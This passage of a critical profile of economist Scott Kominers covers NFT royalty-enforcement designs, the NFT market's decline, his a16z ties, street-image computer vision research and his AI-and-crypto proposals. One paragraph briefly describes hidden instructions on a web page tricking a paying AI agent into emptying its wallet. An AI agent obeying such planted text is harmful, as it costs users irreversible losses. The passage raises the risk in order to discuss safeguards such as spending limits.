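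Creators had tried two ways to stop this, and Blau, Kominers and Matsuoka proposed two more.

| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | The creator bars marketplaces that skip royalties | Someone can always open a new marketplace |
| Allowlist | Only marketplaces that the creator has approved can transfer the token | Every new application needs the creator's permission |
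| Allowlist with deposits | Any marketplace can join by putting down a deposit, which it loses if it skips royalties | Someone has to judge whether it did |
| Right of reclaim | Whoever last paid the creator's fee can take the token back | Traders can put the token in a "wrapper" |

Even with an allowlist, traders can avoid royalties by recording a sale at a price of zero on an approved marketplace and paying each other separately. With deposits, a creator who keeps the forfeited money has a reason to make false accusations. The money could be destroyed instead, but marketplaces would still need to trust whoever decides when a deposit is forfeited.

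The right of reclaim, the most inventive of the four, splits ownership between an asset owner, who has the token in their wallet, and a title owner, who is the last person to have paid the creator a fixed fee. The title owner can take the token back at any time. Suppose the fee is $5 and the title owner sells the token for $100. If the buyer does not pay the fee, the seller can keep the $100 and reclaim the token. A buyer who sees more than a 5 per cent chance of this is better off paying. Someone who receives the token as a gift can usually trust the giver, and someone moving it between their own wallets faces no risk. The program still cannot distinguish a sale from a gift, but it no longer has to, because buyers have a reason to pay the fee and other recipients mostly don't.

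The fee has to be a fixed amount because the program has no access to the sale price, so a creator earns the same from a $100 resale as from a $100,000 one. Buyers who don't understand the system could also lose what they bought. The hardest problem is wrapping, in which a program pays the fee once and holds the token while people trade claims to it. None of the four designs prevents this unless the creator forbids all programs from owning the token, which would rule out many legitimate uses. Blau, Kominers and Matsuoka suggest that creators exclude wrapped tokens from events and other benefits until someone pays the fee again. That would work on people who value the membership, as *The Everything Token* says holders do, but not on people who only want to resell at a profit. The three present their designs as options to explore rather than a finished solution.

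Better enforcement might not make artists richer. According to UBC Sauder, the University of British Columbia's business school, researchers found that artists who set higher royalties tended to charge less for the first sale. On average the price was 4 per cent lower for every 1 per cent added to the royalty rate, and the royalties artists received from 2020 to 2024 did not make up the difference. Some of that shortfall may come from resales on which nobody paid royalties.

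### The NFT market since the book

In January 2022 an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the NFT market would be worth more than $80 billion by 2025. *32 NFT predictions that aged like milk* (Tomlin, 2026) reports that the data company CoinGecko valued it at about $1.7 billion in August 2026. The data company CryptoSlam counted $35.11 million in sales from 617,503 transactions in its weekly tally of 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes. The average was about $57 per transaction.

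These figures don't directly test the book, which came out after the crash and is about using NFTs to build customer loyalty. A membership token that nobody resells could be useful to a company without adding to the sales figures. But Tomlin also found that even most of the leading projects had lost their value, gone back on their promises or shut down. That is stronger evidence against the book, because a network of holders is worth little once the brand stops taking part. There is also little sign of NFTs transforming "multibillion dollar industries", as the authors said they could.

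Kominers continued to make the case in a Project Syndicate commentary written with Kaczynski in February 2024 and in a recorded discussion of the book that July. He does not appear to have responded publicly to the market's later decline.

### Outside interests and a16z Frontier

Kominers has a stake in the success of the technology he writes about. He works for a firm that had raised $9.8 billion for crypto funds by 2026. His website says he advises Quora, Koodos and the trading venue OneChronos, as well as two crypto projects, 1337 Skulls and Thingdoms. He makes puzzle art as NFTs and also collects NFTs, though the website does not list the ones he owns or their value. Penguin (2024), the book's publisher, says he and Kaczynski had spent years "helping launch NFT products".

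He has been open about much of this. The second *Future* essay, for example, recommends Koodos as a way to build an online identity, and discloses in the same paragraph that Esber co-founded the company and Kominers advises it. These interests are still relevant when judging *The Everything Token*. Penguin Random House's page for the book includes an endorsement from Chris Dixon, who runs the a16z fund where Kominers works.

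On 22 October 2026 Dixon announced in *a16z Frontier* that the fund, a16z crypto, would take that name and invest in AI, robotics and other new technologies as well as crypto. He argued that "crypto company" had become a less useful label now that banks and payment firms regularly build products on blockchains. In May a spokesperson had described the firm's latest fund, of $2.2 billion, as "100% dedicated to investing in crypto entrepreneurs" (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Venture giant Andreessen Horowitz drops ‘crypto’ from name of blockchain fund*). Two rival crypto investors, Paradigm and Haun Ventures, had already widened their scope in the same way.

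Dixon did not name the research group, though he wrote that the firm's operating teams would keep helping its companies with technical research. Kominers was a Research Partner at a16z crypto before the change, and neither he nor the firm appears to have announced a new title. Dixon expects blockchains to handle payments between AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks for their users. Kominers had already been writing about AI for the firm.

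## Work with AI and writing about it, 2017–2026

Kominers used AI in his research years before he wrote about it for a16z crypto.

### Measuring streets with computer vision

Social scientists have several theories about why some neighbourhoods improve and others decline, but they lacked a good record of how streets used to look. Asking people to rate photographs is too slow for whole cities, so in *Computer vision uncovers predictors of physical urban change* (2017), Nikhil Naik, Kominers, Ramesh Raskar, Edward Glaeser and César Hidalgo had a computer rate pictures from Google Street View.

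Naik, Kominers and colleagues (2015) explain the method in an earlier version, *Do People Shape Cities, or Do Cities Shape People?* They collected 1,645,760 panoramas from Baltimore, Boston, Detroit, New York and Washington, most of them taken in 2007 or 2014, and paired pictures of the same place from the same angle. They discarded any pair with a blurred, overexposed or blocked picture. A program called Streetscore then estimated how safe each street looked. Its makers had trained it on 208,738 ratings that people gave to 4,109 images.

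Streetscore divides a picture into ground, buildings, trees and sky, measures the layout and texture of each part, and predicts the rating people would give it. Naik and colleagues used only the ground and the buildings, so that bare trees would not make a street seem to have declined. They subtracted the earlier score from the later one and combined the results by census tract so they could compare the changes with census data.

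The average score rose from 7.75 to 9.14, about half a standard deviation. Kominers and colleagues found that neighbourhoods were predicted to improve more if they had a dense population of college-educated adults, already looked good, or were near the city centre or other attractive areas. The second finding fits the "tipping" theory, in which good areas get better and bad ones get worse, but the evidence for that theory in the 2015 version was weak because the worst-looking areas also improved, just by less. In that version, a neighbourhood's income, racial makeup and poverty rate predicted little or nothing.

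The scores measure how safe a street looks, which may differ from how safe it is. They may also reflect taste in architecture, since areas built before 1939 scored highly despite their age. Because people move, the data cannot show whether a better-looking street improves the lives of its residents.

Other researchers have since learned much more from street images. In *Urban visual intelligence*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used them to estimate conditions that the images do not show directly, and accounted for up to 64 per cent of the variation in violent crime. *Changes in the Neighborhood Built Environment and Chronic Health Conditions* (2025) again compared the same city over time, using 434,115 images of Washington and newer image-recognition software based on neural networks.

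Kominers also wrote about AI for general readers. The publications page of his website lists three Bloomberg Opinion columns on the subject: "Robots Can Save Us From Phone Scammers" (2018), "You Might Be a Robot. This Is Not a Joke" (2019) and "Fake AI People Won't Fix Online Dating" (2020).

### Context that moves between AI services

In June 2025 a16z crypto published *AI x crypto crossovers*, a collection of eleven short proposals by its staff. Kominers wrote three alone and two with colleagues. The first is about context, the background information an AI model has about a user or task when it responds.

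Kominers proposes storing the important parts of what a user has told an AI assistant, such as their writing style, current projects and preferred programming language, as "persistent digital assets" on a blockchain. Users now have to repeat this information when they switch assistants, and often when they start a new conversation with the same one. Under his proposal, any AI service could load the assets at the start of a session, and the user would keep custody of the data.

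His simplest example is a video-game player whose difficulty level and key settings carry over to other games. He expects more value in education, where an AI system needs information about what a student already understands and how they learn, and in professional work such as coding. People could also sell context, for example by licensing a package of their expert knowledge for other people's AI systems to use. Kominers notes that something similar already exists without a blockchain on Poe, Quora's AI service, where users can rent out chatbots they have customised. According to its episode notes, a16z crypto's podcast on the collection also has a segment on AI memory and moving it between services.

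The problem is real, but much of it has a simpler solution than a blockchain. Language models read ordinary prose, so a user can keep a text file of background information and give it to each new assistant. A company could store the file and update it automatically. If AI companies refused to release what they had learned about a user, a law could require them to export it in a common format. Kominers argues that blockchains may be the only solution that both works with future systems and commits everyone to staying compatible. But file formats and operating systems did not need a blockchain, and in another proposal in the collection, he and his colleague Sam Broner say these were the first things to make software compatible.

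A blockchain adds a commitment to fixed rules. A company that lets users export their context today can stop tomorrow, and a government can repeal a law, but the rules of an unalterable blockchain program would stay the same. A blockchain also lets strangers trade without a shared platform, which would matter if people really did sell packages of expertise. But it cannot make an AI company read the context. A company that keeps customers because leaving is inconvenient has the same reason to ignore context on a blockchain as to refuse it in a text file.

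Privacy is a bigger difficulty. Context could include what someone is working on, what they do not understand and how they like to be spoken to. Most blockchains are public and permanent, which suits a record of who owns a picture but not a record of a student's weaknesses. Kominers does not say whether the blockchain would hold the context itself or only a record of where it is stored and who may read it.

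If the blockchain held the context in encrypted form, nobody could delete it, and anyone who later obtained the key could read all of it. If the blockchain held only the permissions, the context would be kept in ordinary storage and the blockchain would do much less. In both cases, an AI service that had read the context could keep a copy after the user withdrew permission. Kominers and Esber had already warned about permanent records in their 2021 essay on identity.

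Blockchains designed for privacy weaken the case for portability. In a16z's *Big Ideas 2026* (2025), Kominers's colleague Ali Yahya writes that almost every blockchain lacks privacy, and that adding it ties users to one chain. Secrets are harder to move between chains than tokens, because moving them can reveal details such as the timing of a transaction. Yahya presents this lock-in as a commercial advantage, but for someone who wants to take private context anywhere, it would recreate the problem Kominers set out to solve.

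### Agents, registries and proof of being human

Kominers's other proposals in *AI x crypto crossovers* also use blockchains to connect systems that different people control. In one, AI agents hire other agents. An agent planning a marketing campaign might pay one specialist agent to run statistics and another to make images, without a person approving each step. Kominers wrote that no general market for such services existed yet, and that blockchains could provide open standards for one. He named several companies building these systems, including Halliday, whose protocol is meant to stop an agent from going beyond what its user intended.

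Letting an AI agent make blockchain payments is risky because they usually can't be reversed, whereas a bank can often reverse a fraudulent card payment. If hidden instructions on a web page trick an agent into emptying its wallet, the money usually can't be recovered. Bill Marino and Ari Juels argued in a 2025 position paper that giving AI agents access to cryptocurrency and blockchain programs creates new ways for AI to cause harm. Limits on how much an agent can spend, and whom it can pay, would reduce the losses. But they would also reduce the independence that makes the agent useful, and someone would have to choose suitable limits beforehand.

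Another proposal is a public registry where artists would record their work and AI applications could find the owner, license the work and pay automatically. Kominers acknowledges that people have good reason to doubt this, because the internet has mostly weakened intellectual property. He answers that creators can earn money by encouraging others to adapt their work instead of trying to prevent it. One example is Emergence, a science-fiction series in which fans help invent the world and its characters, and a blockchain records who created what.

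That works when everyone involved wants to take part. It helps less when an AI company has copied an artist's work without permission, because the company can ignore the registry, just as marketplaces could skip NFT royalties. A registry also proves only that someone registered a work on a certain date. If that person had stolen the work, the blockchain would preserve the false claim.

Kominers and Jay Drain Jr., an investor at the firm, propose digital IDs that show a user is human without revealing who they are. They argue that if users control the IDs, no company can withdraw them or charge for access. They acknowledge that few people were using such systems. Such an ID proves that a human obtained it, but not that a human is using it now. Its owner could sell it or hand it to a bot, the same weakness Kominers and Esber had found in reputation points that users cannot transfer.

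Kominers's proposal with Broner concerns programs that people write by describing them to an AI model. Two such programs may do the same job in incompatible ways, and either can break when the software it depends on changes. Broner and Kominers suggest a shared layer that keeps programs compatible and updates continuously. Its users would own it jointly and earn rewards for improving it. They argue that owners would not sabotage something they have a stake in, just as Microsoft would not corrupt its own document format. But an attacker could gain more from one malicious update than their share is worth, and continuous updates would spread the damage quickly.

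### The 2026 research forecast

In December 2025 Kominers predicted that people would use AI for "substantive research tasks" in the coming year. The forecast appeared in *Big Ideas 2026* and again, almost unchanged, as the first item in a16z crypto's *AI in 2026*. He began with his own experience. In January 2025 he had trouble getting consumer AI models to understand how he worked. By November he could give them the kind of abstract instructions he would give a doctoral student, and they sometimes gave new and correct answers.

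He expected this to favour a "polymath" style of research, in which people guess at connections between ideas and build quickly on answers that may be wrong. He saw some value in the models' tendency to make things up, because a wrong answer can still point in a useful direction. To separate good ideas from nonsense, Kominers recommended layers of agents, in which later models evaluate and combine earlier models' output. He wrote that he was already using this approach to write papers, and that others were using it to search patents, make art and, "unfortunately", find new ways to attack blockchain programs.

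His mathematics papers from this period give some idea of what the models did. Kominers (2025), in *Uniform Bounds for Digit-Appending Fibonacci Walks*, studies a game played with the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on), where each number is the sum of the previous two. A player starts with one of these numbers and, at each step, adds digits to the end to make another. Adding a 3 turns 1 into 13, but no single digit turns 13 into a Fibonacci number. Kominers proved that the game always ends if there is a limit on how many digits the player can add at each step, in base 10, binary or any other base.

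The reason is that moving k places along the sequence multiplies a large Fibonacci number by almost exactly φᵏ, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. Appending t digits in base 10 multiplies it by almost exactly 10ᵗ. For very large numbers the two factors would have to be equal, which is impossible because no positive power of φ is a whole number. Other mathematicians had already proved a much tighter limit on the length of the game in base 10, but this argument covers every base.

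*On digit-appending walks along linear recurrences* (Mosahab, Boyyakar and colleagues, 2026), which Kominers co-wrote, extended the result to many other sequences. It also proved that the game can go on forever if there is no limit on how many digits the player can add. For example, adding five digits to 13 can produce the Fibonacci number 1,346,269. Moving k places along the Fibonacci sequence multiplies a number by about φᵏ, where φ is the golden ratio, while adding t digits multiplies it by roughly 10ᵗ. One can always find k and t for which these factors are close enough that the new number is also a Fibonacci number.

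The other solo paper is about Niven numbers, which are divisible by the sum of their digits, as 18 is by 1 + 8. In *Simultaneous Niven Numbers in Arithmetic Progressions for Power-Related Bases*, Kominers (2026) constructs numbers that have this property in two bases at once. One is 16,781,313, which is divisible by 3. It is 100010001 in base 8 and also has three 1s in binary, so its digits add up to 3 in both bases. Spacing the 1s further apart or using more of them gives infinitely many such numbers.

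Both solo papers carry a note on AI like the one in the 2026 lattice paper. Kominers used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also helped with coding for the Fibonacci paper. The paper with Mosahab has no statement about AI. The notes are consistent with AI being a capable assistant, but they do not identify any new idea that came from a model. As far as these papers show, only his word supports his claim about new and correct answers.

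Stronger evidence soon came from other researchers. According to the Harvard Society of Fellows' *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), the physicist Andrew Strominger gave an OpenAI model a problem about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together, that he and his collaborators had been unable to solve. The model solved it in 12 hours. Kominers had mostly described AI as an assistant to a researcher with ideas, so his forecast was too cautious on this point.

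The prediction about polymaths is harder to judge. The best example supporting it is *How a Non-Theorist and Two AIs Proved a Theorem* (Weinhold, 2026). Diana Weinhold, an applied economist with no training in formal mathematics, worked with ChatGPT and Claude for two weeks and proved two theorems in mathematical economics. She later added Google's Gemini as a "hostile auditor", which is close to the layered checking that Kominers described. Strominger's case suggests the opposite, because it took a specialist to know which problem was worth solving. AI may make it easier to work in unfamiliar fields, but people who do so may have no advantage over experts, who can use the same models.

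### Paying models for their contributions

Kominers ends the forecast with a separate claim that using many models together will require better ways to connect them and "properly compensate each model's contribution", and that crypto can help with both. He gives no evidence for this, and AI's success in research is not evidence for it either.

People already pay for models by subscription or by usage. The companies that run the models can charge without knowing whether an answer led to a theorem. Connecting models does not require crypto either. Kominers used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through Poe, with support from Quora, which he advises. Weinhold combined models from three companies.

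Payment by contribution would also be hard to calculate. Suppose one model proposes a proof, a second finds a gap and a third fills it. Without any one of them there would be no theorem, so each model's owner could claim all the credit. Lloyd Shapley, the co-inventor of deferred acceptance, devised a formula in 1953 that would give each owner a third of the credit. But using it requires knowing what every combination of the models would have achieved without the others, which is rarely possible in research. A blockchain could not work out the shares, though it could divide the money once everyone had agreed on them.

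The case for crypto is stronger when agents owned by strangers make very small payments to one another, because card fees can exceed the price of the service. Showing that crypto helps would require evidence that researchers want to buy from such agents and that existing AI services cannot handle the payments.

### AI safety, regulation and jobs

Kominers does not appear to have published anything on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) or on the possibility that AI could cause a catastrophe. *Publications* has no title on either subject. His closest comments are practical, such as the remarks about keeping agents within their users' intentions and telling people apart from bots.

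He also seems to have written little about how governments should regulate AI or how it will affect jobs. His August 2025 *Financial Times* article on regulation, "Crypto Needs a Clear Set of Rules to Thrive", is about crypto. He comes closest to discussing jobs in his proposal with Broner, where they write that a large company might once have paid a consultancy such as Deloitte millions to customise its sales software, whereas one engineer can now build a custom way to view the sales data in a weekend. They use the example to argue that companies will need help keeping so many programs compatible, but do not discuss the effect on consultants.
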